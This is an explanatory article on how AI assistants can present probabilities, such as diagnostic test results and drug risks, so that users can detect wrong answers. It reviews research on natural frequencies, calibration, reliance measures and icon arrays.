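# How AI assistants should present probabilities so users can detect errors

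## What an assistant's probability can get wrong and how catching it is measured

An AI assistant is a chatbot or search tool that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Many questions people ask assistants have a probability as the answer, such as what a positive test result means, how often a drug causes a side effect, whether a used car will soon need a new gearbox, or who will win an election. Some of the probabilities assistants give are wrong but look much like correct ones.

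An assistant can show the same probability as a percentage, a count of people ("3 in 100") or an icon array, which is a grid of small figures, one per person, with the affected ones in another colour. The answer may also include the group of people that the number describes, the calculation behind it, or a remark on how certain the answer is. Psychologists and doctors have studied such forms for decades, mostly to learn which of them people understand, which is a separate question from whether any of them helps a person notice a wrong number.

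### Probability, base rate and conditional probability

A probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely something is. For most questions people bring to an assistant, it helps to read a probability as a share of a group. For example, a 2% probability of having an infection means about 2 in every 100 people in some population have it. If that 2% is the probability before any test or other evidence, it is called the base rate.

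A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Take an invented infection with a base rate of 2%, and a home test that comes out positive for 90% of the people who have the infection and, wrongly, for 5% of the people who do not. Among 1,000 people, 20 have the infection, and 18 of these test positive. Of the other 980, 49 test positive as well. So 67 people see a positive result and 18 of them have the infection, which is about 27%. As a formula, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

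P(infection | positive) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

The probability of a positive test given infection is 90%, more than three times the probability of infection given a positive test. Only the second depends on how rare the infection is. The mammography problem, which researchers have often given to doctors and patients, has the same structure.

### Five kinds of error

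Suppose someone with a positive result from this test asks an assistant for the chance that they are infected. The correct answer is 27%. The assistant's answer can go wrong in five ways.

1. A wrong input figure: the assistant takes the test's false-alarm rate to be 0.5% instead of 5%, and arrives at 79%.
2. A wrong or unstated reference population, the group that a probability describes: the assistant gives 27%, a figure for the general public, to someone whose partner has the infection. If 30% of such partners have it too, the right figure is 89%.
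3. A conditional probability turned round: "The test is positive for 90% of infected people, so you have a 90% chance of infection."
4. A faulty formula or sum: the assistant divides the 18 true positives by the 49 false ones, instead of by all 67 positives, and gets 37%.
5. An estimate stated with too much confidence: the answer is a flat "26.9%", although the base rate comes from one small survey and could lie anywhere from 1% to 4%, which would put the chance between 15% and 43%.

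A reader can find some of these errors from the answer alone. For example, an answer that goes straight from "90% of infected people test positive" to "you have a 90% chance of being infected" has confused two different probabilities. That reasoning is wrong whatever the facts about the infection, because it leaves out the base rate. A reader can also catch an arithmetic error if the answer shows its steps. Both checks require knowing what to look for, but no outside facts. Neither is possible if the whole answer is a number such as "90%" or "37%".

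A wrong input figure is harder to catch. If an assistant starts from a wrong false-alarm rate of 0.5% and calculates correctly, its answer will be consistent. Unless the rate is absurd or clashes with another figure in the answer, the reader has to look it up elsewhere, such as in the leaflet that came with the test. Showing the rate helps only because the reader then knows what to look up.

The reference population is an intermediate case. Anyone who thinks to look can see that an answer names no group. When it does name one, judging whether the group fits often depends on a fact about the reader, such as the partner's diagnosis, that the reader knows and the assistant does not. Knowing that fact lets the reader find the error but not correct it, because the reader would still need a source for the 30%.

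Readers can rarely detect overconfidence from a single answer. They may question a decimal place if the assistant also mentions that the number is based on one small survey. Otherwise, they need other studies of the same question, or the assistant's record over many questions, to tell that the assistant was more confident than the evidence allowed.

A better layout can expose a bad step or a missing population, but users who don't know the correct false-alarm rate still have to look it up.

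### The probability in an answer and confidence about the answer

The percentages in "Your risk is 8%" and "I am 85% sure" measure different things. The 8% means that about 8 of 100 people like the reader will have the condition. The 85% is a confidence statement, which gives the probability that the answer is correct. The two can vary independently. An assistant may be nearly certain that a risk is 8% because many large studies agree, or it may give the same 8% as little more than a guess. When both figures appear in one sentence, a reader can easily make the serious mistake of taking the 85% for the risk.

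On a yes-or-no question, the two meanings coincide. If an assistant is asked whether it will rain tomorrow and answers "yes, 85%", then 85% is both the probability of rain and the probability that the answer is correct.

Researchers test an assistant's stated confidence by measuring calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches actual accuracy. They group many answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were correct. Of 100 answers given at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show miscalibration, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong.

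Good calibration alone does not help users find the wrong answers. An assistant that is right on 70 out of 100 questions and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those figures which 30 answers to distrust. A second assistant is also right on 70, but it attaches 90% to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is just as well calibrated, and a user who checks only the 40 answers marked 40% will come across 24 of the 30 errors. Real users may not read confidence figures this way.

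Developers ask for something like calibration. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to acknowledge relevant uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. An earlier version, published in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), more specifically told the model to express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" and to leave out percentages unless a user or developer asked for them.

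### Understanding a number and catching a wrong one

A typical comprehension test gives people a correct figure and asks them to use it. If someone sees the 27% and can report that about 27 of 100 people with a positive result have the infection, they have understood it. If the same person sees the faulty 79%, they will report 79 of 100. They will have understood that figure equally well, but their estimate will be 52 percentage points too high.

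A format can do well in comprehension tests without helping people detect errors, and a clear format might even make a wrong number more convincing. Detecting an error means noticing that an answer is wrong and showing it by rejecting, correcting or checking the answer. To measure this, researchers need to mix answers they know to be wrong with right ones and record what people do with each.

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people each attempted up to 16 visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their answer each time.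 Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8%). Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The study is small and its puzzles involve no risks or test results, but it is a good reason not to accept "people found it clear" as evidence that people were catching errors.

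### Measures of reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A study has to report both, because it is easy to reduce one while increasing the other.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave ten puzzles each to 100 people in five groups of 20. One group worked without AI. The others saw an AI system's answers, six right and four wrong, and some of these groups also saw an explanation or the system's probability for each answer option. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and the shortfall from 100% is under-reliance. They also measured "error recovery", the share of wrong AI answers that a person both rejected and replaced with the correct one. Recovery is a stricter standard than detection, because a participant who notices the AI's error but picks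 a different wrong option doesn't count as recovering. That must have happened often, since the people without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. In the group that saw explanations written by a language model, agreement was 84.2% and recovery was 16.2%. In the group that saw probabilities, agreement was 75.8% and recovery was 37.5%. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, so even the large gap in recovery could be due to chance.

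If people answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer, researchers can also measure switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. In the three-stage experiment, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. That is sensible only if the more confident people were more often right.

Switching suits questions with a fixed set of options. For an estimate, such as a price or a percentage, researchers use the weight of advice:

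weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it entirely. Suppose a reader first guesses that a positive test means a 67% chance of infection, then sees the assistant's 27%, and settles on 47%. The weight of advice is (47 − 67) / (27 − 67) = 0.5. If the assistant had given the faulty 79% and the reader had moved from 67% to 73%, the weight would again be 0.5, even though the reader would have moved further from the truth. An average weight of advice therefore can't show whether readers detect errors unless researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice and compare the two. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case drops out.

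### Catching errors by doubting everything

A made-up example shows why both kinds of mistake matter. An assistant gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, in each of three formats, and a reader accepts or rejects each one.

| Format | Wrong answers rejected (of 40) | Right answers rejected (of 60) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentage | 8 | 12 | 56 |
| Percentage with a stern warning | 24 | 36 | 48 |
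| Percentage with its steps shown | 24 | 12 | 72 |

If a study counted only caught errors, the warning and the visible steps would look equally good, because each catches three times as many errors as the plain percentage. But with the warning, the reader rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Of the 60 answers rejected, 24 are wrong. That is 40%, the same share as among all the answers, so the reader would do as well by rejecting 60% of answers at random. The warning makes the reader more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong, and the reader makes fewer correct decisions than with the plain percentage. When the steps are visible, all the extra rejections are of wrong answers.

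Cohen and colleagues found a pattern similar to the warning's when they moved from puzzles to logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group again had 20 people, and each person saw six right and four wrong AI answers. Those who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. With probabilities added, recovery was 35.0% (6 more out of 80) and agreement was 55.0% (9 fewer out of 120), while overall accuracy was 47.0%, down from 48.5%. Gaps this small could easily be chance. The group that read a language model's explanations did better on both measures, with 89.2% agreement and 47.5% recovery, though it still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Its accuracy of 72.5% was significantly higher than that of every other group.

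People may also underuse the probabilities they are shown. For the group that saw probabilities with the visual puzzles, the researchers later calculated how well a simple rule would have done. The rule was to take the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well above the next one, and otherwise to keep the participant's own. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with the participants' 60.5%, so the probabilities did help to separate right answers from wrong ones, and people made only partial use of them.

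The value of blanket doubt depends on what users do after rejecting an answer. If they call a pharmacist, the stern warning in the table leads to 16 more caught errors and 24 more needless calls, which may be worthwhile when the drug is dangerous. In the puzzle and LSAT experiments, participants couldn't call anyone, and they gave a wrong answer whenever they rejected a right one.

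## Diagnostic test results given as natural frequencies

In the mammography problem, a 40-year-old woman has a positive mammogram at a routine screening, and the question is how likely she is to have breast cancer. Of the women her age who attend screening, 1% have breast cancer (the base rate). The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer (the hit rate) and 9.6% of the women without it (the false-alarm rate). The correct answer is 7.8%, but David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians had put it between 70% and 80%.

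Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, attributed physicians' errors to the use of percentages rather than to the physicians themselves. They proposed giving the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate. These counts come from taking a group of people without selecting for disease, splitting it into those with the disease and those without, and then splitting each part by test result. Each count is then part of a larger one, and the counts for people with a rare disease stay small at every step.

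### One problem worked two ways

Bayes' theorem is the formula that gave the 27% for the home infection test. With percentages it takes four steps:

1. Women who have cancer and test positive: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 of all women.
2. Women who do not have cancer and test positive: 0.99 × 0.096 ≈ 0.095 of all women.
3. All women who test positive: 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103.
4. The share of these who have cancer: 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

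With natural frequencies, the first two steps are already done. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative mammogram | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The remaining calculation is one addition and one division, both with whole numbers. Anyone who has the 8 and the 95 can ignore the base rate because both counts already reflect it. There are only 8 true positives, for example, because only 10 of the women had cancer.

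Counts do not help if each group is scaled to 1,000 separately. For example, 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 of every 1,000 women without it. Someone who adds these counts would conclude that 800 of 896 women who test positive, or 89%, have cancer. This is wrong because the counts no longer reflect how rare cancer is. Researchers call such counts normalised frequencies, and they are percentages written differently.

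### Where "about 80%" gives itself away

Suppose the woman asks an assistant what her result means, and it answers only "about 80%". She has nothing to check that figure against, and the same would be true of "about 8 in 10". Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) point out in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that a lone "1 of 10" is not a natural frequency, because such a count has meaning only in relation to the other counts in the same tree.

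Suppose the assistant gives its figures as percentages: 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, it gives a false alarm in 9.6% of healthy women, and so a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of cancer. The first three figures are correct but the conclusion is wrong, and it may look supported because it repeats the detection rate. To find the mistake, the user has to know that the three figures need combining, or notice that the 80% first described women who have cancer and now describes women who test positive. She could also check the conclusion by multiplying. If 80% of the 10.3% of women who test positive had cancer, then 8.2% of all women would have cancer and a positive test, which is impossible if only 1% have cancer. But she would first have to work out the 10.3%, which the assistant did not give.

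Counts can show a woman who has tested positive that an assistant is wrong to put her chance of cancer at 80%. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. False alarms far outnumber real cases among the positive tests, so her chance of cancer must be well below half. She can also check the 80% directly, because 80% of the 103 positives would be about 82 women with cancer, and only 10 of the 1,000 have it. The assistant gave the proportion of women with cancer who test positive (8 of 10), but the question was how many of the women who test positive have cancer (8 of 103).

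She can catch the mistake this way only if the answer includes the 95 false alarms. An assistant that makes the mistake may well leave them out, and she would then have to notice that a group is missing instead of seeing a large one. Counts also don't expose a wrong input figure, because counts calculated from a wrong false-alarm rate still agree with one another.

### Experiments in which people worked out the answer

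Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked on every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right to within rounding and the written working showed a valid method. When the problems gave the usual three figures, students solved 16% of those stated in probabilities and 46% of those stated in frequencies. A shorter version gave only two figures (for mammography, 103 of every 1,000 women test positive, and 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive). Students solved 28% of these when they were stated in probabilities and 50% when they were stated in frequencies.

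The students' working also shows how often they made the "80%" mistake of giving the hit rate as the answer. In the three-figure version, they did so in 67 of 433 answers with probabilities (15%) and 36 of 445 with frequencies (8%), so frequencies roughly halved the mistake among people doing the calculation themselves. Frequencies helped less with another mistake, which is to divide the number of women who have cancer and test positive by the number of all women instead of the number who test positive. For mammography, that gives 0.8%. In the two-figure version, students made this mistake 97 times with each format. An assistant that made it would tell a woman with a positive mammogram that her risk of cancer was about a tenth of what it is.

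In a second experiment, with 15 students at the University of Konstanz, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared percentages of a group ("1% of women have breast cancer") with probabilities for one person ("the probability is 1% for a woman"). The students found 60 correct solutions with group percentages and 66 with single-person probabilities, so referring to a group did not by itself help.

Natural frequencies help doctors too. Hoffrage and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the hemoccult test, which detects hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of colon cancer. The base rate was 0.3%, the hit rate 50% and the false-alarm rate 3%, so the chance of cancer after a positive test was about 5%. When 24 experienced physicians got these percentages, their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and one of them was right or close to it. Of another 24 who got natural frequencies, 16 were right.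 The hemoccult problem may have been a favourable one, since physicians given frequencies answered correctly 46% of the time across four diagnostic problems, according to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

The psychologist Dominic Massaro doubted that natural frequencies would work for more than one test, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Hoffrage and colleagues tried them on 64 advanced medical students in Berlin, with four harder problems: a mammogram that could also come out unclear, one test for two diseases, two tests in a row, and three tests. On average the students solved 7% of these when given probabilities and 45% when given natural frequencies. The two-test problem remains manageable because the second test adds only one more split, and the last step is the same as with one test. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, 80 of these have a positive mammogram,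 and 76 of the 80 also have a positive ultrasound. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of the 950 also have a positive ultrasound. So 76 of the 114 women with two positive results have cancer, or 67%.

A little teaching raised these figures further. Another 78 medical students read a two-page sheet on the ordinary mammography problem and then tried two of the harder problems. Of the students taught to put percentages into Bayes' theorem, 18% solved the first and 22% solved the second. Of those taught to turn the percentages into counts first, 40% solved each problem. Among students who learned with counts and then got the harder problems in counts, 73% solved the first and 81% solved the second.

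### Why most people still fail

Students with an hour to spend, especially medical students, are not typical of the people who ask an assistant about a test result. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis that combined 226 estimates from 35 articles. On average, about 24% of participants solved the problem with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities, so about three in four still got it wrong with the better format. In an earlier conference abstract on the project, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), McDowell and Jacobs noted that the advantage was smaller when both versions came with a picture, and when the problem used the short, two-figure form.

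Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg to write out their calculations for two problems, one given in natural frequencies and the other in probabilities. The frequency problem asked for a proportion, so students could answer in a form such as "5%" or "10 out of 200". In 49% of cases, students converted the counts into probabilities. Of those who did, 9% reached a correct solution, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. When given probabilities, only 18% converted them into counts, but 53% of those who did reached a correct solution, compared with 13% of those who did not.

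The students chose their own method, but Weber and colleagues have some evidence that the better mathematicians didn't simply prefer counts. Participants training to teach mathematics at academic secondary schools solved 50% of the problems and the rest solved 21%, yet the two groups used counts about equally often (32% and 35%). The researchers think many students avoided counts out of habit, because German schools teach probability with fractions and percentages, and people tend to apply a method they have practised even when an easier one is readily available. Some students may also feel that counting is not proper mathematics.

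An assistant that works the counts through to "8 of 103" avoids this failure because the user no longer has a calculation to do. The failure could return if the user tries to verify the answer using the method learned at school.

A more serious doubt is that natural frequencies may help little unless the text around them is also rewritten. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) reported seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. With natural frequencies in the wording of earlier studies, 1% to 4% of people found the answer, hardly more than with probabilities (0.5% to 3.4%). Rewriting the text around the same counts raised this to 10% to 28%.

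The changes were small. In a problem about a prenatal test for Down syndrome, the older text gave the false alarms in a separate paragraph, as 799 out of every 9,985 "such women", so readers had to work out which women those were. The new text began "In addition to those 12 women, 799 women will also have a positive result", which names the group and suggests that the two numbers belong together. The new question also followed the order of the "___ out of ___" in the answer. In their fifth experiment, Sirota and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. The old wording produced 1.9% correct answers, the new question alone 6.0%, the new description alone 11.2%, and both together 21.1%. In the same experiment, 87% of the participants solved an arithmetic problem, so arithmetic can't have been the main obstacle.

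In the first experiment, the correct answer was 95 out of 5,045, or about 1.9%. Among the people who read the old wording, 84 gave an answer between 1% and 2%, but only 2 of them had solved the problem, and 70 had just repeated the base rate of 1%. A user whose own rough guess is close to an assistant's figure may likewise take the match as confirmation even when the guess came from a faulty method.

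### Numeracy

Natural frequencies seem to require a fair amount of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave 346 American college students an 11-question numeracy test and two problems, one using natural frequencies and the other using probabilities. When a problem about prenatal screening used frequencies, 27% of the more numerate half and 7% of the less numerate half solved it. For a problem about drunk driving, the figures were 31% and 10%. With probabilities, almost nobody in either half succeeded.

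In the screening problem, 100 of 10,000 babies have Down syndrome. Of those 100, 90 test positive, as do 99 of the 9,900 others, so the chance that a baby who tests positive has Down syndrome is 90 out of 189, or 48%. The most common wrong answers were 90%, which is the hit rate, and 1%, which is both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. When the problem used frequencies, some students also answered "90 out of 10,000". They counted the right cases but divided by all the babies instead of the 189 who tested positive.

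Bramwell, West and Salmon (2006) had earlier found a similar pattern in a study of Down syndrome screening. Obstetricians did better with natural frequencies, but midwives, pregnant women and their companions did not. Chapman and Liu suggest that people with low numeracy may not understand conditional probability well, or may not see which of several counts to use. In either case, the people who most need help benefit least from the format, although an assistant can make that choice of counts easier by leaving out any that the answer does not use.

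### The dispute over why counts help

Researchers largely agree on how to present the numbers, but they have argued for more than twenty years about why that presentation works. According to one account, called ecological rationality, the human mind evolved in a world where people met events one at a time, as when a forager learns how often a canyon has had berries in spring. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. On this account, counts therefore suit the way the mind takes in information. According to the rival account, called nested sets, natural frequencies work because they make it clear which group lies inside which. Any other presentation that did the same should work as well, with or without counts.

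Normalised frequencies can test whether counts help on their own, because they are counts without the nested structure. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, report an experiment by Charles Lewis and Gideon Keren in which 30% of people solved a problem with natural frequencies and only 4% with normalised ones. Sirota and colleagues found much the same with their improved wording (22.7% against 4.3%). These results support the nested-sets account less than they seem to, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had tied their claim to counts from natural sampling from the start. According to Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, both sides accept that counts without the nested structure are not much better than percentages. They disagree about the evolutionary explanation.

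A harder test keeps the structure of natural frequencies but removes the counts. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez did this by using the word "chances". They told people how many chances out of 10 a patient had of showing the symptom, and how many of those chances were associated with the disease. People did well with this wording, which Girotto and Gonzalez took as proof that people can reason about a single uncertain event. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015), which sides with ecological rationality, argues that "3 chances out of 10" is effectively a frequency. Brase had given people such problems and then asked how they had understood "chances". Those who took the chances as frequencies did better than those who took them as probabilities. Both groups had read the same text with the same numbers, so the problem's structure can't explain the difference.

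Numeracy might explain Brase's result if people who are good with numbers are also the ones who think of chances as counts. Chapman and Liu thought this less likely, because Brase could also shift performance with pictures that encouraged one reading or the other. But they found that counts mainly helped students with high numeracy scores, which is odd if the whole species evolved to think in counts. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer frame the question as one of automatic versus analytical thinking, and report that differences in how individuals think predict who solves the problem. That fits the nested-sets explanation better, since an automatic process should depend less on such differences.

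Ayal and Beyth-Marom explain the advantage of frequencies by the number of mental steps a problem takes, without relying on either theory. In their experiments, frequencies helped only when the problem took one step and the data and question were in the same form. People did worse when the problem took more steps, or when the text gave counts but the answer had to be a percentage.

None of the accounts is clearly the best, but they have nearly the same implications for how an assistant should present test results. The answer should use counts from a single population, put the true positives next to the false positives, and give their total. "Of 1,000 women like you, 103 test positive, and 8 of these 103 have cancer" meets every condition that either side has proposed.

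### Solving a problem and checking an answer

In these experiments, people try to solve a problem themselves. Someone using an assistant has to judge a finished answer instead, and the solving rates are a poor guide to how well people would do that.

Spotting a wrong answer could well be easier than working out the right one. To reject "about 80%", a reader only needs to see that the 95 false positives far outnumber the 8 true positives. Many people who could never calculate 7.8% might manage that. But readers can skip to the last line of an answer without looking at every number, as they would have to if they were solving the problem themselves, and a fluent paragraph doesn't prompt them to compare the 95 with the 8.

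Another difficulty, peculiar to this type of problem, is that the correct answer looks wrong. Weber and colleagues remark that most people, including experts, find the correct answer to one of their problems, 5%, astonishingly low. If an assistant wrongly tells the woman with the positive mammogram "about 80%", the answer is roughly what she expected, whereas the correct answer, "about 8%", may look like a mistake. If natural frequencies help here, it may be partly because they make the true figure believable.

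### A single risk: percentages, "x in 100" and "1 in x"

Many of the probabilities people want from an assistant involve no test result and no base rate. If a drug gives 3% of patients a headache, writing that as "3 in 100" makes it a count but not a natural frequency, because it isn't part of a larger frequency tree and there is no calculation to simplify. The evidence from the mammography problem therefore doesn't apply to such numbers. Bodies such as the Cochrane Collaboration and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists recommend natural frequencies, and a developer could misread this as advice to write every risk as "x in 100".

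Percentages work well for single risks. In a randomised trial published in 2011, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz found that people understood the benefits and harms of treatments at least as well from percentages as from frequencies. The format can also change how large a risk seems. Chapman and Liu cite an experiment by Ellen Peters and colleagues (2006) in which people with low numeracy rated a risk of 10 out of 100 as larger than a risk of 10%, while people with high numeracy rated them the same. A reader with low numeracy might therefore find a correct figure alarming, or accept an exaggerated one, merely because of its format.

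The form "1 in x" has its own drawback, because a larger x means a smaller risk. Peters and colleagues (2007) found a similar problem when they asked adults to compare hospitals by staffing. People with low numeracy understood the figures better and made better choices when they saw the number of nurses per 100 patients, where higher is better, than when they saw the number of patients per nurse, where lower is better. The format made little difference for people with high numeracy.

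An assistant might write that one drug causes a rash in 1 in 40 patients and another in 1 in 25, and then wrongly recommend the second as gentler. A hurried reader could easily miss the error because 25 is less than 40. The error would be obvious if the assistant gave the risks as 25 in 1,000 and 40 in 1,000, or as 2.5% and 4%.

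## Drug risks drawn as icon arrays

Counts made test results easier to work out in the mammography problem, but they can mislead when they come from two groups of different sizes. Group sizes often differ in medicine because fewer patients have usually taken a new drug than have gone without it. Suppose researchers followed 900 people with high cholesterol. Of the 800 who did not take a certain drug, 80 died of a heart attack. Of the 100 who took it, 5 did. Even if an assistant reports these four numbers correctly, its user may easily misjudge the drug's benefit by comparing 80 deaths with 5 and overlooking the group sizes.

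The risk of death was 80/800, or 10%, without the drug and 5/100, or 5%, with it. The risk was therefore half as large among those who took the drug:

relative risk reduction = (10% − 5%) / 10% = 50%

A reader who compares only the deaths, 80 against 5, concludes that the drug prevents about 94% of them, or (80 − 5) / 80. Psychologists call it denominator neglect when people judge a risk by the number affected and ignore the size of the group. In an experiment Kimihiko Yamagishi published in 1997, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

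### The experiment with unequal groups

Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic gave the cholesterol problem, with an invented drug called Estatin, to national samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) reviews this experiment and two that followed it. Everyone read the numbers. Half also saw two icon arrays, with a circle for each untreated patient in one and each treated patient in the other. Black circles at the end of each array stood for the patients who died. The researchers asked how many of 1,000 patients would die without the drug and how many with it, then calculated the reduction that the two answers implied. They counted the answers as accurate only if that reduction was exactly 50%.

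When shown only the numbers, 71% of participants with low numeracy overestimated the drug's benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. Other participants saw the group sizes reversed, with 40 of 800 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients dying. The number of deaths alone makes the drug look harmful in this version, and 67% of the less numerate participants and 19% of the more numerate ones underestimated its benefit. Denominator neglect would push the errors in opposite directions in the two versions, which carelessness alone would not do.

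Icon arrays made these errors much less common, as the shares of inaccurate estimates show:

| | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups, numbers only | 74% | 26% |
| Unequal groups, numbers and icon arrays | 42% | 15% |
| Equal groups, numbers only | 56% | 6% |

The last row comes from participants who read about two groups of the same size. More than half of the less numerate participants still got the reduction wrong, so denominator neglect can't explain all their errors. They did better with unequal groups and arrays than with equal groups and no arrays, while the more numerate did better with equal groups and no arrays. An assistant can easily combine equal groups with arrays by converting 80 of 800 to 10 of 100 and drawing two grids of 100.

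Because only the ratio counted, someone who expected 800 deaths per 1,000 patients without the drug and 400 with it would have scored as accurate. The experiment therefore measured how well people understood the drug's relative effect, and they could do well even if they didn't know how likely patients were to die without the drug.

Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) had already found that icon arrays made people with low and high numeracy more accurate, in experiments with 59 older adults and 112 students. In a later experiment with 96 Polish immigrants to the United Kingdom, arrays helped more when the text was in English than when it was in Polish. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suggest that people reading in their second language relied on the picture instead of the text.

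### Seeing the whole group

To compare the risks from the text, a reader has to divide each number of deaths by the size of its group. In the arrays, the 80 black circles fill a tenth of their grid and the 5 fill a twentieth of theirs, so the reader can compare the proportions by eye without dividing.

If this explanation is right, a picture that leaves out the survivors shouldn't help. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review of other experiments by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, reports that an array of only the affected people changes how likely a risk seems. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), found that people comparing two risks respond more strongly to charts of only the number affected. An assistant that drew 80 black circles next to 5, with no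 circles for the survivors, would be illustrating the mistake that arrays are meant to prevent.

*How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* (Tiede and Gaissmaier, 2023) cites eye-tracking research in which more numerate people tended to count the icons in an array and less numerate people looked at the coloured area as a whole. *Asymmetric Shape Variability Biases Proportion Judgments With Icon Arrays* (2026) reports that variation in the icons' shapes can bias the proportion people see, which is a reason to draw them all alike.

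The number of icons matters too. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 858 people in the United Kingdom, mostly women who were pregnant or had given birth. Each person saw risks in one of seven forms: arrays of 10 or 100 people, arrays of 10 or 100 circles, bar charts, pie charts or words. They then picked the larger risk in each of four pairs. People who saw the 100-person array were right 97.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.8% for the next best form. When the risks were 2 in 100 and 4 in 100, which equal 0.2 and 0.4 of a person in a group of ten, 15% of people chose wrongly with the 10-person array and 2% with the 100-person array.

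Bradley and colleagues' participants were unusually well educated (86% had been to university), and almost everyone did well with every format, so we can learn little from the survey about people who struggle with numbers. Participants who answered none or two of its four numeracy questions correctly tended to prefer the 10-person array, but they compared risks better with the 100-person one.

### Arrays against bar graphs and plain numbers

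The best evidence for pictures concerns tasks like the one in the Estatin experiment. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which people compared two or more risks. It rated the evidence as strong for only two conclusions: adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate differences between risks, and such calculations are easier with figures like "12 in 100" than with percentages or "1 in x". On most other questions, there were too few comparable studies to draw a conclusion.

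A bar graph may work as well as an icon array. Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, randomly assigned 407 people to see one or the other. Both graphics showed the risk of stroke and death five years after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. Of the people shown arrays, 61% answered all three test questions correctly, compared with 59% of those shown bar graphs. Among people who had missed at least one question on a test of numeracy and graph reading, the figures were 40% (38 of 96) and 45% (48 of 107). Neither difference was statistically significant. Both graphics had the numbers printed beside them, so people could answer without using the picture.

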